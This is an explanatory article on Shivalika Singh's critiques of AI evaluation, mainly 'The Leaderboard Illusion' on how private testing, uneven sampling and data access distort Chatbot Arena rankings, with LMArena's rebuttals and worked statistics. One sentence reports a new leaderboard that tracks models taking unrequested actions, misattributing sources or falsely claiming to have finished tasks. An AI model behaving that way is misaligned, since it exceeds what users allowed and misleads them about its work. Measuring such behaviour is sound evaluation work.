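# Shivalika Singh on leaderboard distortion and cultural bias in AI evaluation

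## Shivalika Singh's work and how Chatbot Arena ranks models

Shivalika Singh is a machine-learning researcher who studies how people test and rank AI models, especially in languages other than English. Singh is the first author of two papers that dispute well-known measures of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that private testing and unequal access to data distorted the rankings of Chatbot Arena ("the Arena"), a public website where visitors compare two anonymous AI answers and vote for the better one. The Arena's operator, LMArena, disputes much of this. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) argues that English exams still reward knowledge of Western culture after translation.

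The papers deal with two kinds of benchmark, or common test for comparing models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), in which the Arena's organisers set out their method, sorts benchmarks by whether the questions are fixed or fresh, and by whether a known right answer or a human preference decides the score. MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam from 2020 with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, has fixed questions and known answers. It is cheap to run and easy to repeat, but its questions can leak into the text on which companies train their models, and it is a poor measure of how well a model handles open-ended requests. On the Arena, visitors bring their own questions and choose the answer they prefer.

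### Singh's publications

Singh's affiliation on *The Leaderboard Illusion* is Cohere Labs, the research arm of Cohere, which builds language models. Much of Singh's earlier work was for Aya, a project on multilingual models and training data. Language models learn to follow requests through instruction fine-tuning, which trains them on requests paired with good answers. In early 2024, almost all the available examples were in English. For *Aya Dataset* (2024), Singh, Vargus and colleagues worked with fluent speakers to gather human-written examples in 65 languages, with collaborators in 119 countries. They also adapted existing datasets into a much larger collection of 513 million examples in 114 languages. Singh also co-authored *Aya Model* (2024), in which Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues presented a model that follows instructions in 101 languages.

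With *Global MMLU*, Singh's work moved from training to testing. The paper's 23 authors produced versions of MMLU in 42 languages and labelled questions by whether they require cultural knowledge. They posted it in December 2024 and published it at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The CSAuthors bibliography *Shivalika Singh* lists other papers by Singh, including *Kaleidoscope*, a set of multilingual exams for models that read images, and *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*.

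*The Leaderboard Illusion* followed in April 2025. The authors revised it on 12 May and presented it at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The original abstract names Meta, Google and OpenAI. The abstract on the NeurIPS page gives the same figures for "one provider" and "the top two providers", where a provider is a company or laboratory that submits models to the Arena.

### The Arena from research project to company

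Researchers at UC Berkeley and several other universities started the Arena in spring 2023 under LMSYS, a research collective. In September 2024, LMSYS gave the project its own website to make it more independent, as described in *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). On 17 April 2025 the founders announced a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., as SiliconANGLE reported in *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025). Singh and co-authors published their criticism the same month.

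LMArena raised $100 million in May 2025 and promised in *LMArena and The Future of AI Reliability* (2025) that "commercial sustainability should never come at the cost of community trust". It raised another $150 million in January 2026 and reported 50 million votes in its funding announcement. That month it also changed its name to Arena, and *LMArena is now Arena* (2026) reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. In October 2026 it raised a further $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo Insights in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

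The company has begun to rank models on alignment as well as preference. *短短10个月几乎翻倍* (2026), a Chinese report by IT之家 on the October funding, describes a new leaderboard that tracks whether models take actions the user did not request, attribute facts to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task.

LMArena's revenue comes from a service, launched in September 2025, that sells detailed performance analysis to AI laboratories and other businesses. By June 2026 the service brought in $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. LMArena now earns money from the industry whose products it ranks, which it did not yet do when Singh and co-authors collected their data. The votes also have commercial value. Explaining the venture firm Lightspeed's 2025 investment, Bucky Moore of the firm called the Arena's record of votes "one of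 the most valuable data assets in AI" and said that laboratories use it to improve their products.

### From a vote to a score

One comparison on the Arena is called a battle. A visitor types any prompt, and the site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. The visitor can vote for either answer, choose "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models until one seems better. The site reveals the names only after the vote. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page from November 2026, describes essentially the same procedure. Only votes cast while the models were anonymous count towards the ranking, and Chiang and colleagues used keywords to filter out conversations that mentioned a model or company by name.

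By January 2024 the organisers had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. English accounted for 77% of the conversations. The average model had about 8,000 votes, spread over many opponents, so most pairs of models had few direct comparisons.

Which pairs meet is a choice that the organisers make. Chiang and colleagues proposed to favour pairs where one more vote would do most to shrink the uncertainty. If the outcomes for a pair have standard deviation σ and the pair has met n times, the expected gain from another battle is

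σ/√n − σ/√(n+1)

and the site shows each pair in proportion to that gain. Under this rule a pair with 100 battles would come up about a thousand times as often as an equally unpredictable pair with 10,000. Whether LMArena followed the rule in practice became one of the points in dispute.

The simplest way to rank the models would be by the share of battles each one wins, but a model that happened to meet weak opponents would then look strong. Since December 2023 the Arena has instead used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every model i a single strength βi and assumes that

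P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βj − βi)).

A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. A win over a strong opponent raises a model's estimate more than a win over a weak one, and shared opponents allow a comparison between two models that have never been paired. Chiang and colleagues also give less weight to each vote from a frequently shown pair, so that these pairs do not dominate the fit. The Arena previously used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts ratings after each game. The organisers switched to Bradley-Terry, which fits all the votes at once, because it gives better statistical estimates.

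To make the strengths look like chess ratings, LMArena rescales them:

Arena score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β.

In its technical note on extensions to the model, LMArena describes this step as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, which is exact if the model uses powers of 10 rather than powers of e. The rescaling doesn't change the model's predictions.

Suppose one model scores 1,400 and another 1,300. The gap in β is 100 × ln 10 / 400, or about 0.576. Since e^(−0.576) is about 0.562, the stronger model should win 1 / 1.562 of their battles, which is 64%. A 10-point lead gives a predicted win rate of only 51.4%, so models near the top of the table can swap places over differences that a single user would hardly notice. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 50 points to every model's score would leave the predicted win rates the same.

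Because the votes are a sample, each score comes with a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value. LMArena's current ranking method uses these intervals to give each model a range of possible ranks alongside its raw position. If a model's interval runs from 1,390 to 1,410, and exactly two other models have intervals entirely above 1,410, its best possible rank is third. LMArena has also released the code that calculates the leaderboard as a package named Arena-Rank, which still uses Bradley-Terry.

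### What the scores depend on

Singh and co-authors build their criticism on three conditions that Bradley-Terry needs in order to give reliable rankings.

- **Unbiased sampling.** The battles behind each published score must be a fair sample of how that model performs. A provider that tests several versions and publishes only the best result breaks this condition, because the winner probably had some luck.
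- **Unchanging evaluation conditions.** All the battles must measure the same thing. Singh and colleagues use an example from sport: if Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at both chess and tennis, one can guess how Tom would fare against Ronald at chess, but not at tennis. On the Arena, the mix of languages and topics changes over time, and a model that has left the site keeps a score from the older mix.
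- **A connected network of comparisons.** A chain of battles must link every model to every other. If two groups of models never meet, nothing in the data fixes the distance between them. Links alone are not enough, either: if every battle between the groups goes the same way, the calculation can always improve its fit by pushing them further apart, and no finite answer exists.

No real leaderboard meets these conditions perfectly, and the organisers knew that their model was an approximation. Chiang and colleagues cite a standard result that such estimates still converge in large samples, with usable error bars, even when the assumed formula for win rates is wrong. The ranking can therefore be reliable even though preferences among chatbots do not follow the formula exactly. But this result does not protect against selective publication, because the calculation leaves out any scores that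 a provider has withheld. It also does not show how a model that left the Arena in 2024 would perform on prompts from 2025. The dispute therefore depends on how far the Arena departed from the conditions, and by how many points those departures changed the scores.

### How the study began

Cohere entered two of its Command models on the Arena in March 2024 and added Aya Expanse in October. Aya Expanse is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. The study began after the team noticed that it seemed to appear in far fewer battles than proprietary models, which companies keep closed. In November 2024 they asked the organisers why, and during those discussions they learned that some providers were testing several unreleased models in private. As far as the team could tell, only a few companies knew about this option.

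In December 2024 the organisers published a post on their policies, in which they committed to showing models at a consistent rate. Singh and co-authors believe that their questions partly prompted it. They continued to see uneven rates and many models under code names, so they began a systematic audit. As part of it, they entered private models of their own to measure what a provider could gain. They sent their recommendations to the organisers before publication. In their NeurIPS slides, Singh, Nan and colleagues give two reasons for the study: this experience as participants and the "lot of interest in being top of this leaderboard".

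### The evidence and who collected it

The audit covers about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers. It combines four main datasets that differ greatly in size and in what they can reveal.

| Data | Size | Period | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past battles | About 2 million | April 2023 to January 2025 | LMArena's public releases, plus 43,729 battles that LMArena shared with Cohere |
| Leaderboard snapshots | About 14,300 records on 243 models | January 2024 to April 2025 | LMArena's public files |
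| Prompts to Cohere's models | 197,217 single-turn conversations | November 2024 to April 2025 | Cohere's own records |
| Scraped battles | 5,864 | January to March 2025 | A program that the authors ran on the Arena |

The 2 million battles are of limited use. Around 90% of the public ones lack the prompts and answers. They also can't be used to identify private testing, because LMArena appears to remove battles with unreleased models before it releases the data. The evidence on who tested in private comes almost entirely from scraping.

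To identify which companies were testing models privately, the authors' program opened about 150 battles a day and asked both models who they were. It then asked a question too easy to distinguish them, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. The Arena discards votes from conversations in which models reveal their identity, so these votes should not have affected any model's score. When an unknown model consistently named a company, the authors attributed it to that company. They acknowledge that some attributions may be mistaken, because models can be wrong about their own origin, and they published the code names and invited corrections. They also warn that their three-month sample coincided with Meta's preparations to release Llama 4, so it may understate private testing by companies that were not preparing a launch.

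The paper also has a conflict of interest, because Cohere competes on the Arena and eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere or Cohere Labs. Several of the proposed reforms, such as more even sampling, would probably help Cohere's own models. The other five authors came from universities and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, but some of them also had a stake in the reforms, since the paper lists Stanford, Princeton and the Allen Institute among the institutions whose models received little Arena data. The paper discloses Cohere's participation in its introduction and lists the models that the company submitted.

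I don't think this is a reason to dismiss the findings, since Cohere obtained some of the data by being a participant. But it does limit how much a reader can check. Anyone can recount the leaderboard snapshots, while the prompts from Cohere's records and the battles that LMArena shared with the company are private.

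## Private testing and publishing only the best score

A company preparing to release a language model usually has several candidate versions, trained on slightly different data or with different settings. The Arena lets companies test these unreleased versions, called private variants, on its visitors under code names. A provider makes a best-of-N submission when it tests N private variants and publishes only the one with the highest score. Singh and co-authors argue that this inflates scores, and that only a few companies had the chance to do it. LMArena replies that the inflation is tiny and that every provider could test as many models as it liked.

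### How many private variants the audit found

Singh and colleagues attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, based on battles that their program collected in early 2025. OpenAI and Nvidia had two each, and xAI, Alibaba, Reka and StepFun had one each. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. They found another 16 Meta variants in about 500 further battles on the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images, which brought Meta's total to 43.

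The paper's totals are less consistent than its counts for each company. The text gives 64 private models from 10 providers, but the published list of code names adds up to 56 on the main leaderboard and 75 with the image leaderboard. The authors also say Meta tested its 27 variants in a single month, March, but their records show two of them already on the site in February. Either way, Meta tested far more variants than anyone else in the sample.

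The attributions depend on the models' answers to an automated question about who made them. The evidence is ample for many models, such as "kronus", which named Meta 73 times, and "enigma", which named Google 220 times. But seven of the 27 models attributed to Meta have names beginning "unicorn-engine", and the authors had only 18 answers from those seven combined.

Relying on what a model calls itself can also credit it to the wrong company. Many companies build on Meta's open-weight Llama models, and a model built on Llama may call itself Llama. The two Nvidia models in the sample mentioned both Nvidia and Meta, so the authors could assign them correctly, but a model that mentioned only Llama would have been counted as Meta's. LMArena's own experimental models, which pass each prompt on to another company's model, called themselves ChatGPT or a Google model, but the authors recognised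 them by their code names.

Other errors would make the count too low. The authors could not identify 14 private models. LMArena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere from January 2025 onwards, while the audit lists six, so the program probably missed some. LMArena did not dispute the figures for Meta in its reply.

The authors suspect that private testing began before the period they sampled. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and a second Google model retook the lead the next day. They argue that a company is unlikely to top the leaderboard twice in a week unless it is testing several versions at once. This is plausible, but the two launches don't show how many other versions Google tested and withheld.

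### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025 a Meta model named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental reached second place on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the Maverick model Meta had just released. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the released model did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen.

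In an explanation quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also said that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy did not match what the site expected of providers. It published more than 2,000 of the battles, promised to add the released version to the leaderboard and said that it would update its rules.

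The problem was that the score belonged to a model the public could not get. The experimental model may have fully earned its score without any luck, in which case more votes would only have confirmed it. The episode also shows that a company can make a model with Arena voters in mind and release a noticeably different one.

### Why the highest of several scores is too high

Suppose a provider submits the same model 50 times under 50 code names. The scores will differ a little because each copy meets different users and opponents. The highest score belongs to the luckiest copy, so publishing only that score overstates the model's performance on average, even if the scores vary only slightly. The average of all 50 scores would be about right.

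The size of the error depends on how noisy each score is. A vote between two equally strong models is like a coin toss, with a variance of ½ × ½ = ¼. In the Bradley-Terry model, each such vote carries ¼ of a unit of statistical information about a model's strength β, so after n votes the standard error of β is

1 / √(n/4) = 2/√n.

One unit of β equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Arena points, which makes the standard error

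σ ≈ 347/√n points.

With 3,000 votes, σ is about 6.3 points. Singh and colleagues approximate the expected excess of the best of N identical variants as σ√(2 ln N), which gives 17.7 points for 50 variants. That formula is meant for very large N and overestimates the excess here. The exact expected maximum of 50 draws from a normal distribution is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, or about 14 points. LMArena estimates about 11 points from a simulation that starts with real Arena data.

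For identical models, the two sides are close. A model that gains 14 points by luck appears to win 52% of its battles against an equal opponent, rather than the true 50%.

LMArena's estimate does assume 3,000 votes, however. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it describes this as the minimum on the Arena. Yet in its public reply LMArena wrote that it had been publishing the scores of privately tested models after 2,000 votes, and its current rules ask for at least 1,000, "typically more". Fewer votes mean more noise, so the choice of minimum matters:

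| Identical variants tested | Expected excess at 1,000 votes each | Expected excess at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Small errors in score can also cause large errors in rank, because many models have nearly the same score. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, treated the Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and simulated new votes from them. They added one to five copies of each model in turn and recorded the rank of its best copy. Some models rose seven places or more with a single extra copy. The gains were larger on specialised leaderboards, such as the one for coding, where each pair of models had fewer votes. A model whose score is not close to any other model's would gain little.

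LMArena's other defence is that the advantage from a lucky score shrinks over time. It keeps collecting votes after a model's release, and these new votes don't tend to favour the model. If LMArena pools them with the old ones, a lucky gain of 14 points based on 3,000 private votes falls to 7 after 3,000 new votes, and to less than 2 after 27,000. This is a good argument about a model's score months after release, but a weaker one about launch week, when a high position attracts the most attention.

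### When the variants really differ

Companies have little reason to test 50 copies of one model. They test different versions, some better than others, which makes the dispute harder to settle.

Singh and co-authors simulated this by drawing the true scores of a family of variants from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200. For each number of variants from 1 to 50, they repeated the draw 100 times and averaged the highest scores. They reported that testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points. LMArena objected that this result comes entirely from the spread the authors chose for the distribution, and that the Arena's data does not determine that spread.

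LMArena is right about this. The revised paper describes the same graph in two ways: the main text reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while an appendix reports a gain of 50 points from 20. The first figure requires variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second requires about 27. The appendix does treat identical and different variants separately, which answers part of LMArena's criticism, but the 100-point claim remains.

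The appendix also works through a more modest case, in which the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant receives 3,000 votes. The authors give the expected gain as about 56 points. (Their formula actually gives 59, since 56 leaves out the voting noise.) The exact calculation is as follows:

- The variance of the observed scores is 20² + 6.3², or about 440, so their standard deviation is about 21.
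- The best of 50 should score 2.25 × 21, or about 47 points above the family's average.
- True differences account for 400 of the 440 units of variance, which is 91%, and for the same share of the gain. About 43 of the 47 points therefore reflect a better model, and about 4 are luck.

The authors call the whole gain "selection bias" and write that it does not disappear no matter how many votes the Arena collects. That name is misleading, because the part that remains even with many votes comes from the provider finding a model that voters do prefer, and the published score describes that model correctly. LMArena argues that helping to select the best model "is part of a benchmark's job", and in its introduction to the platform it presents private tests as a way for companies to learn what to release.

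Singh and co-authors have two better arguments, one of which is about fairness. In another simulation, they compared a weaker family of models, whose maker tested several variants, with a stronger family whose maker submitted only one. The weaker family ranked higher. If only some providers can test several variants and publish the best, the leaderboard partly measures who had that opportunity. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the disadvantage, because a provider without private tests can still choose among its candidates using its own evaluations, although these are a poorer guide to what Arena visitors will like.

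They also argue that success on the Arena is not the same as general quality. Candidate versions often have different strengths, and a clear lead on the Arena can lead a developer to choose the version that suits Arena voters. The 43 points in the example are a real improvement on the Arena, but they may matter much less to a company that wants a model for legal documents. Maverick is the best evidence for this concern. Willison had also been suspicious because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model he preferred for everyday work, ranked only 20th, but one person's preference is weak evidence against thousands of votes.

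How much private testing raised scores depends on how widely the tested variants differed. LMArena has the withheld variants' scores and could answer this by publishing the spread of those scores without naming the companies.

### The test with Cohere's models

Singh and colleagues could not see other companies' private scores, so they ran a small experiment on the live Arena in March 2025. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that reads images, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

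LMArena objected that the authors had left out the confidence intervals it had supplied for the identical copies. It gave the scores as 1,054 (the paper has 1,052), with a margin of roughly 20 points, and 1,069, with a margin of 27. The two intervals overlap widely, and with margins of this size, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more over a quarter of the time.

The overlap means that the scores are not evidence that either copy is better. The authors already knew that the copies were equal. They were arguing that chance alone could separate equal models by several places, and the result supports this. It doesn't show how much a provider would gain on average, because it comes from a single pair and the scores would have moved closer together with more votes.

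The 38-point gap between the larger models is less likely to be due to chance. If those scores were about as noisy as the smaller models' scores, two equally strong models would differ this much only 2–3% of the time. But the authors describe the figures as "the extreme ends" of the scores obtained, so the gap may be wider than usual. Arena voters probably preferred one version, and Cohere could have used the test to find out which. This is evidence that private testing is useful to a provider, but only weak evidence that it makes published scores wrong.

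### Whether the policy was secret

Singh and co-authors call private testing of many variants an "unstated policy" for preferred providers. LMArena answers that its rules on unreleased models have been public since 1 March 2024.

LMSYS (2024) told providers in the May 2024 version of those rules that they could test unreleased models anonymously. LMSYS would keep a model on the site until its rating settled or the provider withdrew it, and then share the result privately. It would list only models available to the public. Readers could learn from this that private tests existed and that some scores would never appear. But LMSYS did not mention testing several variants at the same time, which is the practice at issue. LMArena more or less conceded this omission in its reply by promising to "explicitly state" in a future version that all providers may test multiple variants.

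The two sides also disagree about who had access. LMArena says that any provider can submit as many variants as it wants if there is capacity, and that large laboratories submit more because they develop more. It adds that Cohere ran nine tests, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. The authors reply in the paper that Cohere had never tested a private variant before this study, and that its tests on the main leaderboard were experiments to measure the advantage.

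Cohere's tests therefore show that LMArena would accept such requests from a smaller company that knew to make them, but not that other providers knew. The absence of academic laboratories from the audit fits the authors' view, but it also fits LMArena's, since a university group may have only one model to submit. I think the evidence supports a charge of poor disclosure better than one of deliberate favouritism.

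After LMArena replied to the criticism, Singh, Nan and colleagues still listed "Private testing & handpicking scores" as their first finding in their slides for NeurIPS 2025.

### Proposed remedies and the current rules

Singh and colleagues accept that private tests have good uses, such as letting the public try models still in development. They ask LMArena to publish the score of every variant, with no option to retract it. They also want a publicly disclosed limit on private variants, for example three at a time for each provider. The limit would have to cover all of a provider's models together, because LMArena can't check the size or type of a model that runs on the provider's own servers.

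In the example of identical models with 3,000 votes, a limit of three would reduce the expected gain from luck from 14 points to about 5. Publishing every score would show readers how many attempts were behind a result, but it would not correct the winning score. In the simulations by Hays and colleagues, the luckiest copy still rose even though every copy was public.

Hays and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which each provider must rank its own models in advance. No model may then receive a higher score than any model its provider ranked above it. If a provider submits two identical copies and ranks copy A first, a lucky result for copy B no longer helps, because A's score caps B's. However, a provider may rank the model it cares about most first to protect it from the cap, even if another is better. Hays and colleagues also point out that a simpler solution for private tests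 is to calculate the public score only from votes cast after release. The provider can still choose the best variant, but lucky results from private testing don't count toward the public score.

In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised to label a score "provisional" if the provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to keep the label until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. If the private votes remain in the calculation, a model that gained 14 points by luck over 3,000 private votes would still have about 9 of those points after 2,000 fresh votes.

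LMArena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, extend the "preliminary" label to the score of every model that a provider tested anonymously and then released. The label stays until LMArena has "enough fresh votes", but LMArena does not specify how many that is or whether it then discards the private votes. It expressly allows providers to test multiple variants, subject to capacity, and sets no limit on how many. Up to 80% of battles may include an unreleased model.

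The rules also deal with the problem that Maverick exposed. A provider that wants a leaderboard score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, LMArena removes the model until it can retest it.

Once LMArena starts testing a public model, it will not stop the test, and it publishes the result. But providers can withdraw an unreleased model at any point and keep its score private.

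## Unequal data, sampling and the removal of models

A provider with a model in the Arena usually runs it on its own servers. The site sends visitors' prompts there, so the provider can keep every prompt its model receives. This traffic doesn't include the vote or the rival model's answer. If another company hosts the model, its maker may see none of the prompts. According to Singh and colleagues, such a maker had to use public data or ask LMArena for a sample, which covered 20% of the battles involving its models.

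### Who received the data

Singh and co-authors estimated each company's share of the data by counting how often its models appeared in battles. OpenAI had 20.4% of all appearances and Google had 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they had 62.8%, which is 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and UC Berkeley. Proprietary models had 61.4% of appearances. The 83 open-weight models, such as Llama and Google's Gemma, whose licences restrict some uses, had 29.7%. The remaining 8.8% went to 41 open-source models, which have permissive licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0.

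These figures understate how many prompts the largest companies saw, because every prompt goes to two models. If the Arena paired models at random, 63% of battles (0.796²) would include no OpenAI model, so OpenAI would have seen about 37% of all prompts. The figures also leave out private tests, because LMArena removes those battles from its public data. In Cohere's experiment, going from one private variant to three raised its share of prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%. But the figures count every appearance as data for the model's maker, although Meta may receive nothing when another company hosts a Llama model.

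LMArena objected to the 8.8% figure and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The paper's 8.8% covers only open-source models, while LMArena also counted open-weight ones. The paper's figures for the two groups add up to 38.5%, which is close to LMArena's number. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) describes the 40.9% as the share of battles "involving an open model". If that were literally true, open models would make up only about 23% of appearances under random pairing, so LMArena probably meant the share of appearances, as the paper did.

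LMArena was right that 8.8% is the wrong number for open models in general. But the larger point of "The Leaderboard Illusion" still holds, since by the paper's counts the average proprietary model appeared about 1.7 times as often as the average open one. Some of that gap may come from how long each model stayed on the site, which this comparison doesn't account for.

### How often the Arena shows each model

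A model's sampling rate is the share of a day's battles in which it appears. Singh and co-authors measured it with the program they ran on the Arena in early 2025. For each provider, they reported the highest daily rate that any of its models reached, using only days with at least 100 recorded battles.

| Provider | Model | Day in 2025 | Battles | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | enigma (private) | 31 January | 52 of 152 | 34% |
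| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 28 February | 34 of 100 | 34% |
| xAI | anonymous-test (private) | 28 February | 22 of 100 | 22% |
| Meta | gaia (private) | 19 March | 27 of 151 | 18% |
| Cohere | grapefruit-polar-bear (private) | 21 February | 18 of 165 | 11% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Tulu 3 8B | 17 January | 6 of 175 | 3% |
| Reka | margherita-plain (private) | 9 March | 5 of 151 | 3% |

The daily counts are small, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom. With 34 battles out of 100, the true rate was probably between 25% and 43%. With 5 out of 151, it was probably between 1% and 8%.

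The choice of the highest day is a bigger problem. Google had about 25 models in the sample and Reka had one, so Google had many more chances to record an unusually high day. Peaks also tend to come just after a launch and are a poor guide to a model's usual rate. The highest rates are more striking than the 3% rate, which is not necessarily unfair. If 60 models were in rotation, even sampling would put each of them in 2 of every 60 battles, or 3.3%.

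LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the user experience. It also shows new models more often so that their scores settle quickly. Some of the data fits this explanation. Microsoft's Phi-4, a small open-source model, reached 12.6% in January 2025, and DeepSeek-V3 reached 13.2%. The figures for 19 March fit it less well. Three private Meta variants made 58 appearances in 151 battles that day, while the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 32B, also dated March 2025, made five.

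"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that LMArena use the sampling rule its own organisers had proposed, which favours pairs where another vote would most reduce uncertainty. The paper found no evidence that the site followed this rule. The rule would stop LMArena from giving extra battles to leading models whose scores had already settled, but it would still favour new models, including private variants, because they have few votes. It would also show older models less often as their votes accumulated, so it would not solve the problem of inactive models.

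Uneven sampling doesn't necessarily distort the scores. If a model has few battles but they are representative, its score is less precise but not too low on average. In July 2025 LMArena improved the weighting that offsets uneven sampling, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The company warned that this would widen the confidence intervals and produce more ties. It states in its current rules that the scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling rates. Reweighting the votes doesn't change which companies received the prompts, however.

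LMArena's rules have also become less specific about sampling. The 30 April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, described sampling of public models as "typically uniform", with exceptions such as extra exposure for new or leading models. The current version still allows an exception for user experience but omits the example.

### Training on Arena data

Unequal access matters more if the data helps a company raise its score. To test whether it does, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, the same base model that Cohere uses in its Command family. Arena data made up none of the training mix for one version, 30% for another and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each version trained for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, so all three received the same amount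 of training.

Singh and her co-authors then compared the three versions' answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that LMArena's researchers had selected from the Arena. GPT-4o chose the better answer in each pair. They also tested the three versions on MMLU.

| Arena data in training | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
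|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, an increase of 26.4 percentage points, which the paper's abstract describes as a relative gain of "up to 112%". The best version only matched Llama. Most of the improvement came from the first 30% of Arena data.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, and that the result therefore doesn't show a 112% gain on the Arena. The authors defend the test by citing a 98.6% correlation between its rankings and the Arena's.

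That correlation is weaker support than it seems, because it compares different models, and when models differ widely in ability, the more capable ones tend to do well on both tests. A change that raises one model's ArenaHard score may not raise its Arena score by the same amount. Training on Arena data might teach a model a style that GPT-4o rates more highly than human voters do. It could also teach a style that human voters rate more highly than GPT-4o does, since the training data came from the Arena.

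*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compares the Arena's human ranking with rankings from an automatic judge, which scored every model against one fixed opponent, or anchor. For a dozen anchors, Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings, was between 0.43 and 0.54. A tau of 0.5 means that two rankings put 75% of model pairs in the same order. The study used other models and a different measure of agreement, so its figures don't refute the 98.6%, but they suggest that automatic judges can be a poor substitute for Arena voters, especially when the models are close.

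The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps a small model score better with an automatic judge on Arena-style prompts. It doesn't show how many Arena points a large company would gain, and the authors have no direct evidence of which companies trained on the data. Entering the three versions of the model on the Arena would have been a better test.

The MMLU results are also weak evidence of overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of one test at the expense of general ability. The version with the most Arena data scored only 0.6 points below the version with none. Practice at answering chat requests probably wouldn't help much with multiple-choice questions, so open-ended requests from outside the Arena would have tested the concern more directly. Singh and co-authors have reasons to think such requests would differ from the Arena's. The Arena limited prompts to 12,000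 characters, and a released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

### Repeated prompts and access to the data

The Arena's main protection against overfitting is that visitors keep asking new questions. The authors tested this by looking for repeated prompts in Cohere's records of single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025. Removing duplicates shrank the data by 20.1% on average, and by 26.5% in March. In January, 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word, or 9% when prompts with nearly the same meaning were included.

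Having last month's prompts gives a company a limited advantage, since more than 90% of December's prompts did not return in January. Knowing which subjects and languages are common on the Arena is probably more useful than memorising answers. LMArena was already filtering out some repeated prompts, and it strengthened the filter in July 2025. The filter caps the number of votes kept for the most frequent prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes.

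Researchers disagree about whether to restrict the data or open it up. In 2024, LMSYS said that it released only 20% of the data because of the risk of overfitting and leaks. Singh and co-authors want to make access more equal by sampling models more fairly and limiting private variants. In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo argues that such limits would come too late, because large companies would keep the data they had already collected and could buy similar data elsewhere. He proposes releasing everything, so that every provider can train for the Arena equally well. This would make the competition fairer but also encourage providers to build models for the Arena. He accepts this, and thinks it would force people to ask how much a high Arena score should matter.

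LMArena became somewhat more open in 2025, when it promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, along with the models' names, from 1 July. It said only that it might share some of the prompts and answers, so outsiders would be able to check the scores but not train on the same data as the companies. In its current rules, LMArena no longer promises to share all the votes and says it releases "a fraction of the data". It still gives conversation data to providers that test unreleased models, so a company that runs more private tests can collect more data.

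### Models that left the Arena

LMArena can't keep every old model in rotation, because some companies switch off access to their older models and battles with outdated models leave fewer for new ones. Singh and colleagues object to how LMArena chose which models to remove and to its failure to announce many of the removals. They use the term "silent deprecation" for cutting a model's sampling rate to nearly zero without listing the model as retired.

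Singh and co-authors found that 205 of the 243 public models had averaged 10 or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025, although LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. The paper describes all 205 as silently removed, but percentages in its appendix imply that about 38 of them were on the official list, which leaves about 167 that were removed silently.

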